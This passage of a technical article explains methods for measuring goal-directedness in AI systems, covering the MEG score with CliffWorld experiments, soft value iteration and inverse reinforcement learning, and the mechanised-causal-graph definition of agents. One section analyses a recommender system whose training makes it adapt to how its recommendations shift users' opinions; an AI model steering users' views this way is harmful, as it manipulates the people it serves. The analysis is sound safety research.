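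In this example the seeker scores 0.69 toward both the cheese and survival. If the cheese made no difference to survival, the seeker would still score 0.69 toward the cheese but 0 toward survival.

The theorem fails without the condition that $M$ blocks every path. The square where the mouse ends up lies between its move and the cheese, but the seeker scores 0 toward the square and 0.69 toward the cheese. The square doesn't block every path, because the position of the cheese affects both which way the mouse moves and whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that wants cheese wants to be on the left in some trials and on the right in others, so it shows no consistent preference for either square. If $M$ also includes the position of the cheese, $M$ blocks every path, and the seeker scores 0.69 toward $M$, as the theorem requires.

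MacDermott and colleagues conclude that observers don't have to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goal-directedness. If tomorrow's variables block every path to next week's, a system that is goal-directed toward next week's variables must also be goal-directed toward tomorrow's. The converse is false, and the score can't show whether the system wants the intermediate state for its own sake or as a means.

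### The CliffWorld experiments

In CliffWorld, the 4 by 10 grid, the system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner. The squares between them along the top row are the cliff. With probability 0.3, wind moves the system an extra square up, so walking directly below the cliff is dangerous.

MacDermott and colleagues calculated two scores for each policy. The known-utility score uses the environment's reward. For the unknown-utility score, they trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units to find the utility function of the system's position that gives the highest score. The result depends on the network's random starting values, so the figures are averages over several runs.

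One experiment extended the goal region to 1, 2, 3 or 4 squares along the top row and the back column, and scored an optimal policy for each size.

| Length of goal region | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

These scores are totals for a whole episode. With four possible moves, each decision can add at most $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so a score of 37.8 requires at least 28 decisions. That score means a typical episode is about $10^{16}$ times as likely under the goal as under random movement.

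The known-utility score falls by more than half as the goal region grows to three squares. MacDermott and colleagues explain that doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate optimisation when more policies do well. An optimal policy's score is the maximum for the task minus the entropy of the most random policy that is still optimal. In a larger region, the system can probably move around inside the goal without losing reward, and each decision with two equally good moves adds at most $\ln 2$ to the score instead of $\ln 4$.

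The unknown-utility score stays high because the optimal policy heads for the nearest part of the region. A narrower goal of only those squares explains the behaviour just as well, and fewer policies achieve it. Maps of the squares the policy visits confirm that, with a region of length 4, it keeps to the same small part.

MacDermott and colleagues say that the known-utility score decreased as the task became easier, but it rises again from 16.8 to 18.9 between lengths 3 and 4. The score is deterministic, so random variation can't explain the rise. It may occur because a larger region can reduce the number of equally good routes. Suppose that the goal is two squares to the right of the start and two squares up in an open grid, and that the trial ends there. There are six shortest routes, and an optimal policy scores $4 \ln 4 - \ln 6 \approx 3.75$. Adding a second goal three squares to the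 right of the start leaves a single shortest route and raises the score to $3 \ln 4 \approx 4.16$, even though the task is easier. The paper doesn't discuss the rise, and this explanation is untested.

The unknown-utility score should never be lower than the known-utility score if the network can represent the environment's reward, which seems easy for a grid of 40 squares. At length 1, however, the unknown-utility score is 34.3 and the known-utility score is 37.8. The search evidently missed the best utility function, which left the score at least 3.5 too low. MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck and gives only a lower bound. The other unknown-utility scores could be too low by similar amounts, so the differences among scores ranging from 32.1 to 35.4 probably don't mean much.

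In the other experiment, the goal was a single square and the policies were epsilon-greedy.

| $\varepsilon$ | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall to almost 0 as the policy becomes random, as they should. The 2.4 at the top of the table reflects the steep drop noted earlier, a 94% loss at a 10% error rate.

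In the ledge example, such a drop came from the low $\beta$ needed to account for occasional falls. $\beta$ has to be so low because the falls reduce average utility. The epsilon-greedy mouse averaged only 7.4, while a mouse that chose at random among the three safe moves would average 9. Similarly, an epsilon-greedy policy in CliffWorld loses so much reward to the cliff that much more random policies can match its average.

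The unknown-utility score falls by only 24%, from 34.3 to 26.1, which is about the drop that the randomness alone would cause. If the policy has one best move at each step and picks uniformly among all four moves 10% of the time, even a predictor that knows the policy exactly beats random guessing by 1.04 per decision instead of 1.39, which is 25% less. The low known-utility score of 2.4 is therefore mostly due to the severe penalty, and a researcher who saw only that score would underestimate how regularly the policy heads for the goal.

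The known-utility score also rises slightly between $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.9$. The unsigned score is 0 only when the policy's average utility equals the random mover's, and it increases whether the average is above or below that. The policy with $\varepsilon = 0.9$ therefore probably did worse than random, in which case the signed variant would have given it a negative score.

The two experiments cover one small grid, and MacDermott and colleagues describe them as preliminary. Every policy was either optimal for a known reward or a noisy version of an optimal policy. None came from training, and none followed a simple habit unrelated to the reward, like the wall follower of Orseau and colleagues. The experiments therefore show that the score behaves sensibly as a policy known to pursue a goal gets noisier, but they don't test whether the score can distinguish a system with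 a goal from one without.

### Later work

MacDermott and colleagues hoped to apply MEG inside neural networks, by measuring how goal-directed a network is toward utility functions of its own hidden states. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) does something similar but doesn't calculate MEG. It represents each state by the average of the language model's internal activations in that state, and assumes that the state's value is a linear function of those activations. A Boltzmann policy chooses among moves according to the value of the state each one leads to, and the researchers fit the values so that this policy predicts the model's actual moves as well as possible. They fit the values separately for activations from before and after the model's written reasoning.

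The researchers minimise the negative log-likelihood of the moves. Subtracting the result from the negative log-likelihood under random choice would give something like the unknown-utility score for a system that looks only one step ahead. However, the researchers want to know which states the model values, and the fitted values alone don't show how much better than chance those values predict the model's moves.

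Other work cites MEG but measures something else. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* compares a model's moves in a gridworld with an optimal policy. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* keeps MEG's random baseline, but its capability-based score measures how well a system performs instead of how predictable it is. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) discusses MEG in relation to when a group counts as a single agent. It argues that any notion of goal-directedness must account for what the supposed agent would have done in different circumstances. MEG does this only for circumstances that occur in the causal model, such as cheese on the left and cheese on the right.

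## Computing the scores in finite decision processes

The Boltzmann formula gives the model's predictions directly when a mouse makes a single choice. If the mouse makes several choices in a row, the value of each move depends on what the mouse will do afterwards, so calculating a score requires planning. The usual method works backwards from the last decision.

### Soft value iteration

Ordinary value iteration finds an optimal policy by giving each state the value of its best move. Soft value iteration replaces this maximum with a sum in which every move counts. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the principle of maximum entropy. For a task with $T$ decisions and no discounting, the recursion is

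$$Q_t(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[\beta\, r(s') + V_{t+1}(s')\bigr], \qquad V_t(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},$$

starting from $V_{T+1} = 0$. The policy is then $\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$. MacDermott and colleagues divide $Q$ and $V$ by $\beta$, which gives the same policy.

For example, suppose the mouse starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares and makes two moves. Its utility is 1 if both moves are to the right, which takes it to the right-hand end, and 0 otherwise. Let $\beta = 1$.

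If the first move was to the right, the second move has $Q = 1$ for right and $Q = 0$ for left. The mouse goes right with probability $e/(e+1) \approx 0.73$, and the soft value of its square is $\ln(e+1) \approx 1.31$. If the first move was to the left, nothing the mouse does can help, so it moves at random, and the soft value is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The first move compares these two soft values, and the mouse goes right with probability

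$$\frac{e^{1.31}}{e^{1.31} + e^{0.69}} = \frac{e+1}{e+3} \approx 0.65.$$

It reaches the end with probability $0.65 \times 0.73 \approx 0.475$.

Weighting whole paths, as in the earlier example with the two doors, gives the same answer. The path to the goal has weight $e$ and the other three have weight 1, so its probability is $e/(e+3) \approx 0.475$. Gleave and Toyer prove that this holds in any world without chance, and that the sum of the weights, called the partition function, equals $e^{V_1}$ at the starting square.

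The shortcut fails when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a mouse can take a crumb worth 1 or a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal probability, and $\beta = 1$. Weighting each outcome by its probability and by $e$ raised to its reward makes the mouse gamble 79% of the time, as if it could choose the gamble's outcome. Soft value iteration averages over chance and applies the soft maximum only to choices, so the gamble has $Q = 0$ and the mouse takes it 27% of the time. CliffWorld needs the full recursion because its wind is random.

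### Fitting beta to a known utility function

The algorithm that MacDermott and colleagues give for a known utility function repeats three steps:

1. Run soft value iteration with the current $\beta$.
2. Subtract the average utility of the resulting policy from that of the observed policy.
3. Multiply the difference by a step size and add it to $\beta$.

When the two averages match, the algorithm returns the fitted policy's advantage over random guessing.

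This works because the advantage has a single peak. The log-probability of each move is $Q - V$, and most of these terms cancel when added along a path. For a policy with average utility $u$ and $|A|$ moves to choose from at each step, the sum is

$$\beta u - V_1(\beta) + T \ln |A|,$$

where $V_1(\beta)$ is the soft value at the start. This soft value is also the highest total of $\beta$ times average utility plus entropy that any policy achieves. For a given policy, that total is a straight line in $\beta$. The highest of a set of straight lines curves upward, and subtracting it from $\beta u$ leaves a curve that bends downward everywhere. The slope of this curve is the difference in step 2, so following it uphill leads to the best $\beta$.

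Now suppose that the observed mouse moves right with probability 0.9 each time. It reaches the end of the corridor with probability 0.81. The soft policy's probability is $e^\beta/(e^\beta+3)$, which equals 0.81 when $e^\beta \approx 12.8$, so $\beta \approx 2.55$. The score is

$$2.55 \times 0.81 - \ln(12.8 + 3) + 2\ln 2 \approx 0.69,$$

and the maximum is $2 \ln 2 \approx 1.39$. (The similarity to the one-step maximum of $\ln 2$ is a coincidence.)

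With a step size of 1, the algorithm goes from $\beta = 1$ to 1.33, then 1.59, and reaches only 2.35 after ten steps. Dividing each difference by the variance of the model's total utility, which is Newton's method when the environment is deterministic, gives 2.34, 2.54 and 2.55 in three steps.

### When the best beta is infinite

A mouse that always moves right has an average utility of 1. Every soft policy with a finite $\beta$ sometimes errs, so its average is lower. The difference between the two averages is therefore always positive, and $\beta$ grows without limit. The score at each $\beta$ is $\ln 4 - \ln(1 + 3e^{-\beta})$, which is 1.05 at $\beta = 2$, 1.37 at $\beta = 5$ and within 0.0002 of its maximum, $\ln 4$, at $\beta = 10$. The score stays finite because it depends on the soft policy's predictions, which can't become better than certain.

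The algorithm approaches this limit slowly, however, because the steps shrink as the soft policy improves. In the corridor, with a step size of 1, the error after $k$ steps is about $1/k$, so reducing it below 0.001 takes about 1,000 steps.

Calculating the limit directly avoids this. The limiting policy chooses uniformly among the best moves only if each leaves equally many optimal ways to finish, although MacDermott and colleagues omit this condition in their proof. Suppose the goal is three squares to the right and one up. Three of the four shortest routes begin with a step to the right, so the limiting policy starts that way with probability 3/4. Choosing uniformly at each step would give an entropy of 1.21, below the maximum of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. The correct method is to find the best moves with ordinary value iteration, then run the soft recursion on those moves alone with all rewards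 set to 0.

### Searching for an unknown utility function

If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts the function's parameters $\theta$ along with $\beta$. At each step, it moves $\theta$ in the direction that raises the observed policy's average utility relative to the soft policy's.

The simplest example has a separate utility for each square. Suppose the mouse in the corridor again moves right 90% of the time, and all utilities start at 0, so the model moves at random. The mouse finishes at the right-hand end 81% of the time and the model 25%, so the first step raises that square's utility by the difference, 0.56, times the step size. The utility of the left-hand end falls by 0.24 times the step size, because the mouse finishes there only 1% of the time. The search can eventually find utilities with which the model predicts the mouse as well as possible, such as 0 for finishing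 at the left-hand end, $\ln 9$ in the middle and $2\ln 9$ at the right-hand end. These raise the score from 0.69 to 0.74. The original utility function gives the same utility to finishing in the middle and at the left-hand end, so it doesn't explain why the mouse usually turns back to the right after a step to the left.

With a table of utilities, the single-peak argument still holds, because the score depends on the products of $\beta$ and the utilities, and the soft value curves upward in those products too. A neural network's output is a more complicated function of its weights, so the search can stop at a peak that isn't the highest. The true score is the highest that any utility function gives, so the result is still a lower bound, provided that soft value iteration is exact.

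CliffWorld has only 40 squares, so a table would have been enough there and would have removed the risk of stopping at a local maximum. Even with a table, $\beta$ would still have approached infinity slowly, which may also have contributed to the shortfall of at least 3.5 in the unknown-utility score.

In the published algorithm, the line that updates $\theta$ adds the step to $\beta$ instead, which must be a misprint. The formula for the derivative also leaves out a factor of $\beta$. If $\beta$ is positive, this omission only changes the step size, but if $\beta$ is negative, it sends the search in the wrong direction.

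### What the calculations cost

One round of soft value iteration sums a term for every decision, state, move and possible next state. CliffWorld has 40 squares, four moves and at most two landing squares per move, which gives at most 320 terms per decision. An episode of 50 decisions with 100 updates of $\beta$ would need about 1.6 million terms. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a personal laptop.

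The method of Orseau and colleagues needs less planning than computing MEG, which requires planning again after every update to $\beta$ because the soft policy changes. Their method solves the MDP once for each goal, because changing the error rate $\varepsilon$ doesn't change which moves are optimal. After that, the calculation takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of steps. For four goals and the 66-step route to the blue balloon, that is 264 probabilities. The switching prior multiplies this by 50, to 13,200.

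Both methods need more computation as the list of goals grows. With 400 goals, Orseau and colleagues' method would solve 400 planning problems, and MEG with 100 updates per goal would solve 40,000. The unknown-utility algorithm doesn't need a list of goals, but it plans again after each change to the utility function.

Kenton and colleagues look for agents by intervening on a system, and the number of experiments they need depends on the number of variables. Their basic procedure, leave-one-out causal discovery, tests whether one variable affects another by varying the first while holding all variables except these two fixed. To rule out an effect, the experimenter has to try every combination of settings of the other variables. With $n$ variables of two settings each, there are $2^{n-1}$ combinations for each variable left out, or $n2^{n-1}$ experiments in all.

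Every ordinary variable also has a mechanism, which counts as a variable that the experimenter must be able to change. With $m$ ordinary variables, the total is therefore $m4^m$.

| Ordinary variables | Variables including mechanisms | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 192 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 10 | 5,120 |
| 10 | 20 | 10,485,760 |

The first row describes the version of the mouse world in which the mouse can slip on ice. Its variables are the mouse's choice, position and utility. Only 32 of the 192 experiments leave the mouse's decision rule free to change, and they involve four different environments that the mouse would have to learn. But each experiment takes many trials, since the experimenter has to compare probabilities.

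If the experimenter treated each step's state, move and utility as separate variables, thirty steps of CliffWorld would give 90 variables and require about $10^{56}$ experiments, far too many to run, even with only two settings per variable. Kenton and colleagues note that faster discovery algorithms exist but usually require stronger assumptions. A researcher can also reduce the number of experiments by describing the task with a few coarse variables.

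### What the researcher needs access to

| Calculation | Planning problems | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Agent versus device | One for each goal | One recorded trajectory and a model of the environment |
| MEG, known utility | One for each value of $\beta$ tried | The policy or recorded trajectories, and an environment in which to run other policies |
| MEG, unknown utility | One for each update of $\theta$ and $\beta$ | The same |
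| Leave-one-out causal discovery | None | The power to set every variable and mechanism, and a system that can adapt to the changes |

Neither likelihood-based method requires control over the system itself. MacDermott and colleagues point out that MEG can't be computed from observational data alone, because the algorithm has to find out how other policies would do in the same environment. The algorithm can do this with a simulator and doesn't need an explicit causal model. If the utility function is known, the algorithm doesn't need the system's individual moves either, because the formula above uses only the average utility.

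This average can be misleading when there are few trajectories. Gleave and Toyer note that the cancellation used to derive the formula depends on the recorded transitions following the environment's true probabilities, which they do only approximately in a finite sample. If the wind in CliffWorld happened to be favorable in the recorded episodes, the policy's score would include the effect of that luck.

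Causal discovery requires the most access. Unlike a mouse, a trained network with fixed weights can't learn that the odds have changed, so the experimenter would have to retrain it in each new environment. Kenton and colleagues therefore treat the policy and its training process together as the agent.

### Larger worlds

The number of states grows quickly when the state has several parts. In a 40-square grid where the agent and a piece of cheese can each be on any square, there are 1,600 states, and a second piece of cheese makes 64,000. Soft value iteration has to visit all of them. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the partition function the main computational challenge in maximum-entropy IRL for large or continuous domains, where researchers estimate it from sampled trajectories.

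Estimating the average weight from random paths can give a wrong score. In the corridor at $\beta = 2.55$, the average weight of the four paths is 3.95, but a sample of ten random paths has a 6% chance of missing the rewarded path. The estimate is then 1, and the mouse that goes right 90% of the time scores 2.06, which is above the theoretical maximum. The logarithm of a sampled average is too low on average, so scores calculated this way tend to be too high and no longer give a lower bound. If the goal were 20 moves away, only about one random path in a million would reach it. Researchers therefore sample from a policy trained to pursue the current utility function.

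Training that policy takes a lot of computation because maximum-entropy IRL usually solves for the policy in an inner loop while an outer loop updates the reward. According to *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025), this is feasible when a table can hold every state but very difficult computationally in high dimensions. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) reports that the nested loops can also make training unstable. Some recent methods take only one or a few steps of policy improvement for each reward update, and *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) aims to remove the loop altogether.

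These shortcuts can help find a good utility function, but a researcher would still finally have to solve the planning problem accurately once, for the utility function the search found. A half-trained policy isn't the soft-optimal policy for any particular utility function, so its predictions may be better or worse than MEG allows.

Bayesian IRL, on which the agent half of Orseau and colleagues' method is based, has been harder to scale. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments such as small, discrete MDPs. The original sampling method proposes a reward, plans with it, and decides whether to keep it, possibly thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order. Their program, ValueWalk, samples the optimal action values first and then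 calculates the reward that would produce them:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

This takes one step and no planning. Sampling remained slow in larger problems. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggested that continuous spaces would need variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it.

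Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) combined the two ideas in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL). They tested QVIRL on 100 random 8 by 8 gridworlds, with five demonstrations of five steps in each. Its 90% credible intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for an earlier variational method. It also learned to play the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders from raw pixels.

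None of this yet gives a goal-directedness score. The agent-versus-device posterior depends on the likelihood of the whole agent mixture. Bayesian IRL only compares one reward with another, so it treats this likelihood as a constant that cancels. Variational inference can provide a lower bound on the likelihood, but QVIRL's training objective is only similar to the standard bound and isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound itself.

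A method can also play well but predict the expert's moves poorly. In Pong, QVIRL's average return of 19.7 was close to the maximum of 21, but its log-likelihood on the expert's held-out moves was −2.09. If that is an average per move, as it appears to be, it is worse than the −1.79 from choosing at random among Pong's six moves. The other three methods had log-likelihoods of −8.8 or lower. A goal-directedness score based on any of these predictions would have given no evidence that the expert had a goal, even though it was trained to win.

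## Finding agents by changing what their actions do

If the cheese is nearly always on the right, a mouse that goes right to get it makes the same moves as a mouse that would go right anyway, so no score calculated from those moves can separate the two. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects, so they separate the two by changing those effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe would not adapt, so it isn't an agent.

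Kenton and colleagues posted the idea in 2022 and published it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. They see it as one way to spell out the intentional stance. They also propose using adaptation to test whether a system is trying to influence something or merely happens to influence it.

### A mouse on ice

Their example is a version of the mouse world with an icy floor, where the mouse can't see the cheese before it moves. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. The mouse chooses a direction ($D$). It ends up in the square it chose with probability $p = 0.75$, and otherwise slips to the opposite one. Its position ($X$) then affects whether it gets the cheese ($U = 1$) or misses it ($U = 0$).

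A mouse that goes right gets the cheese with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$, and a mouse that goes left gets it with probability 0.30. In general, the advantage of going right is $(2p-1)(2q-1)$.

| Chance of ending up in the chosen square ($p$) | Chance that the cheese is on the right ($q$) | Success rate going right | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | Right |
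| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | Right |

Kenton and colleagues call $D$, $X$ and $U$ object-level variables, which take a value every time the mouse runs. Each also has a mechanism variable, written with a tilde, which determines how it depends on its direct causes. $\tilde X$ sets the value of $p$, $\tilde U$ sets the value of $q$, and $\tilde D$ is the mouse's decision rule, which here is its probability of going right.

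Changing $p$ or $q$ for every trial from then on is a mechanism intervention, since a mouse that learns between trials can adapt to it. The mouse can't adapt to a push in a single trial. To measure $\tilde D$, the experimenter watches many trials after the mouse's behaviour has settled. (An exact measurement would take infinitely many.)

A mechanised causal graph shows both kinds of variable, with arrows showing which mechanisms affect each other. Causal modellers usually assume that mechanisms don't affect each other. For example, air gets colder with altitude according to the same law in every country, however mountainous the country is. The mouse breaks this assumption because its decision rule depends on $p$ and $q$, and the method looks for this kind of dependence.

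### From experiments to decisions and utilities

The first step is the leave-one-out procedure from the previous section, which draws an arrow wherever it finds that one variable affects another. With $q$ held at 0.9, a mouse that learns will switch from right to left when $p$ falls from 0.75 to 0.25, so there is an arrow from $\tilde X$ to $\tilde D$. With $p$ held at 0.75, it will switch when $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.1, so there is also an arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$. There are no arrows from $\tilde D$ to $\tilde X$ or $\tilde U$, because the ice and the cheese don't respond to the mouse's decision rule.

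The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it cares about the ice only because of the cheese. To detect this, Kenton and colleagues distinguish terminal arrows from the rest. An arrow from $\tilde W$ to $\tilde V$ is terminal if two things are true:

- $\tilde V$ still responds to $\tilde W$ when $W$ no longer affects anything
- $\tilde V$ stops responding to $\tilde W$ when $V$ no longer affects anything

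The experimenter cuts a variable off from its effects by changing the mechanisms of the variables it affects so that they no longer depend on it. This also has to be a mechanism intervention, so that the mouse can learn about the change.

For the ice, the experimenter sets $q = 0.5$, which makes the mouse's chance of getting the cheese the same in both squares. The advantage of going right is then 0 for every value of $p$, so the mouse stops responding to the ice, and the arrow from $\tilde X$ is not terminal. Getting the cheese doesn't affect anything else in the model, so there is nothing to cut and the mouse still responds to the cheese's position. The arrow from $\tilde U$ is therefore terminal. If the experimenter then sets $p = 0.5$, the mouse lands at random whichever way it goes and stops responding to the cheese's position.

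A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leads from its mechanism. The mouse's move is therefore a decision, getting the cheese is a utility, and the mouse's position is neither. If a model has several decisions and utilities, the ones connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. A model without terminal arrows contains no agents.

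### What the correctness proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the true decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to a single agent and contains at least one of each.
- After every mechanism intervention, every agent chooses optimally in every situation.
- If several decision rules are equally good, the agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
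- Only decision rules adapt for the sake of their effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any deterministic way, and the agents can learn about the change.

Without all five, the procedure still finds any decision that influences something the agent cares about enough to adapt to, provided the model includes that thing and the experimenter can change it. But it may also label other variables as decisions.

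Real learners probably won't always choose optimally. Random errors do little harm to the test, since a mouse that errs 20% of the time still shifts from going right in 80% of trials to going right in 20%. A learner that stops exploring is a bigger problem. Suppose the mouse has learned that going right works 70% of the time and going left 30%, and no longer tries going left. When $q$ falls to 0.1, its success rate on the right drops to 30%. That equals its old estimate for going left, so the mouse has no clear reason to switch, although going left would now work 70% of the time. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that the mouse doesn't adapt.

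Current AI systems can make this mistake. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), which tests how well programs based on language models learn unfamiliar games, describes a program running Claude Opus 5 in the game GemForge. After one failed attempt to combine gems, the program adopted a rule never to combine third-tier gems. It then treated its map of recipes as complete and repeated the same plan. If the experimenter had changed the rules for those gems, the program would probably not have found out.

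A learner that keeps its old habits when nothing favours a change also breaks the fixed order. With $p = 0.5$, both moves are equally good, so a mouse will probably keep going whichever way it learned to go earlier. An experimenter who uses mice with different histories might think that the mouse still responds to the position of the cheese when its choice has no effect. The arrow from $\tilde U$ would then fail the test for terminal arrows, and the mouse wouldn't count as an agent. Training a new learner for each experiment would avoid this.

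Kenton and colleagues regard the assumption about groups as the most restrictive and give two examples that violate it. In one, a person and a robot take turns acting and share the person's utility function, which the robot has to infer from the person's actions. The procedure treats them as a single agent. In the other, one player's choice affects its own utility only because a second player adapts to that choice. The procedure identifies the second player as an agent but not the first.

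An experimenter can easily control the mechanisms in a gridworld, but this is much harder when one of the mechanisms is how people form opinions.

### A recommender and its users

Kenton and colleagues apply the method to a proposal for making recommender systems safer. A system rewarded for clicks may push users toward extreme views, because those views make their clicks easier to predict. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. The model describes the user's opinions as they were before the recommendation, so the system seems to get no reward for changing them.

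The causal model has five variables: the user's original opinion, the model of that opinion, the recommendation, the user's opinion afterwards and the predicted clicks. The later opinion has no effect on the predicted clicks, so Everitt and colleagues concluded that the system had no incentive to influence that opinion.

This conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Engineers commonly fit them to data on past users. If people started to react differently to recommended content, the data would change, and so would the predictions and the policy that training produces. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of the later opinion to the mechanism of the predicted clicks, and another from that mechanism to the decision rule. The system adapts to how its recommendations change people, which is the test for goal-directed influence. If the engineers obtained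 the predictions in a way that didn't depend on these reactions, the first arrow would disappear, but the original diagram would look the same.

The example also shows why an arrow counts as terminal only if it disappears when the responding variable no longer affects anything. The mechanism of the predicted clicks responds to users' reactions even though nothing in the model depends on the predicted clicks. The arrow therefore isn't terminal, and the procedure correctly labels only the recommendation as a decision.

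### Frozen policies and the processes that make them

Suppose a researcher trains a simulated mouse on the ice with $q = 0.9$ until it always goes right, then stops training. If $q$ falls to 0.1, the mouse keeps going right, and its success rate falls from 70% to 30%. No change to the ice or the cheese alters its decision rule, so the frozen policy is not an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. A mouse trained from the start with $q = 0.1$ learns to go left, so the training process together with the policy it produces is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, and about a thermostat together with its designers.

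They acknowledge that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. This is a good argument if the purpose is to explain behaviour. The mouse goes right because that was the way to get cheese during training, and this remains true after training ends. For a frozen recommender, it matters whether training would have produced a different policy if users had reacted differently, because this shows whether the policy depends on how it changes people.

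A drawback of this test is that it can classify identical objects differently. One rock falls into a pipe and happens to block it, while a plumber cuts another rock to the same shape to block the same pipe. Only the second rock would have been a different size if the pipe had been wider, so only the second is part of an agent. Filan's bottle cap is like the second rock, since a factory would presumably make wider caps for wider bottles, so the cap and its factory together are an agent, although the cap alone is not.

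In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of their work, Ryan Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers. He suggested a narrower category of "proper agents" that are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but ants probably wouldn't quite qualify. He called these thoughts half-developed.

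Another reader of Kenton and colleagues' summary objected in a comment that most people think of an agent as a physical system and would not expect the term to include the process that created the system. The reader thought "consequentialist" would be a less loaded word.

A policy with frozen weights may still adapt if it has a memory. In another case from *Learn2Play Bench*, a program running Claude Opus 5 had to assign guests to rooms. Its notes recorded that actors and scholars couldn't be neighbours and that guests carrying lanterns couldn't use certain rooms, but it filled the rooms greedily and had no safe room left for the last actor. Between episodes, it changed its plan to keep some rooms in reserve, apparently without any retraining. Its score rose from 100 to 115, but the guests had also changed, so the rise may not be due to the new plan. The rules presumably stayed the same,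 so the case doesn't show whether the program would have adapted to new ones.

### Which variables are mechanisms?

MacDermott and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind *Discovering Agents*, object that the method doesn't define what makes a variable a mechanism. Their own mouse world has the same causal structure as the mouse on ice, apart from the labels. The procedure finds an agent if some of the variables count as mechanisms and no agent if none do, although MacDermott and colleagues regard the two models as essentially the same. Carey similarly thought that the definition worked well once somebody had divided up the variables, but objected that a physical system doesn't come with such a division.

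Everitt's reply points to an appendix that derives the division from a repeated game. In the game, a gambler pulls one of several levers, gets a payout, and then pulls a lever again. The first payout depends on the machine's odds, and the gambler's rule for the second pull depends on the first payout. If the researcher leaves the first round out of the model, an arrow remains from the odds to the gambler's rule. The researcher then treats the odds in both rounds as one variable and the rules in both rounds as another. The mechanisms are what carries over between rounds, and the arrow between them represents learning.

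This works for a mouse that learns only between trials, but some systems don't separate learning from acting so clearly. The reader who preferred "consequentialist" pointed out that an agent capable of reflection can change its policy in response to a single event, and that other agents may plan for this. In that case, events within a round affect mechanisms in the same round.

Whether a variable counts as a decision or a utility also depends on which other variables the researcher includes in the model. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer's blueprint, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. If the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and accuracy is a utility. If the researcher leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if they leave out accuracy instead, it becomes the utility. All three descriptions are reasonable,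 since somebody designed the blueprint to get a particular thermometer and wanted that thermometer for its accurate readings.

Even the number of agents found can depend on which variables the researcher models. In a common reinforcement learning design, a critic predicts the reward for each move and an actor takes the move with the highest prediction. On the ice, the critic predicts 0.7 for going right and 0.3 for going left. If $p$ falls to 0.25 while the critic's predictions stay fixed, the actor keeps going right. The actor therefore responds to the predictions, and the critic to the ice. The procedure finds two agents, an actor whose utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen move and a critic whose utility is the accuracy of that prediction. If the researcher models only the move, the position and the reward, the procedure finds one agent, whose utility is the reward.

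Christiano pointed out to Kenton and colleagues that it seems reasonable to model the critic as the only agent. But analysing that diagram would lead to the clearly false conclusion that the system isn't trying to influence the mouse's position or its reward. Kenton expects that including more or fewer variables will rarely affect whether there is an agent at all, but he has no result that shows this.

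### Gradual and practical measures

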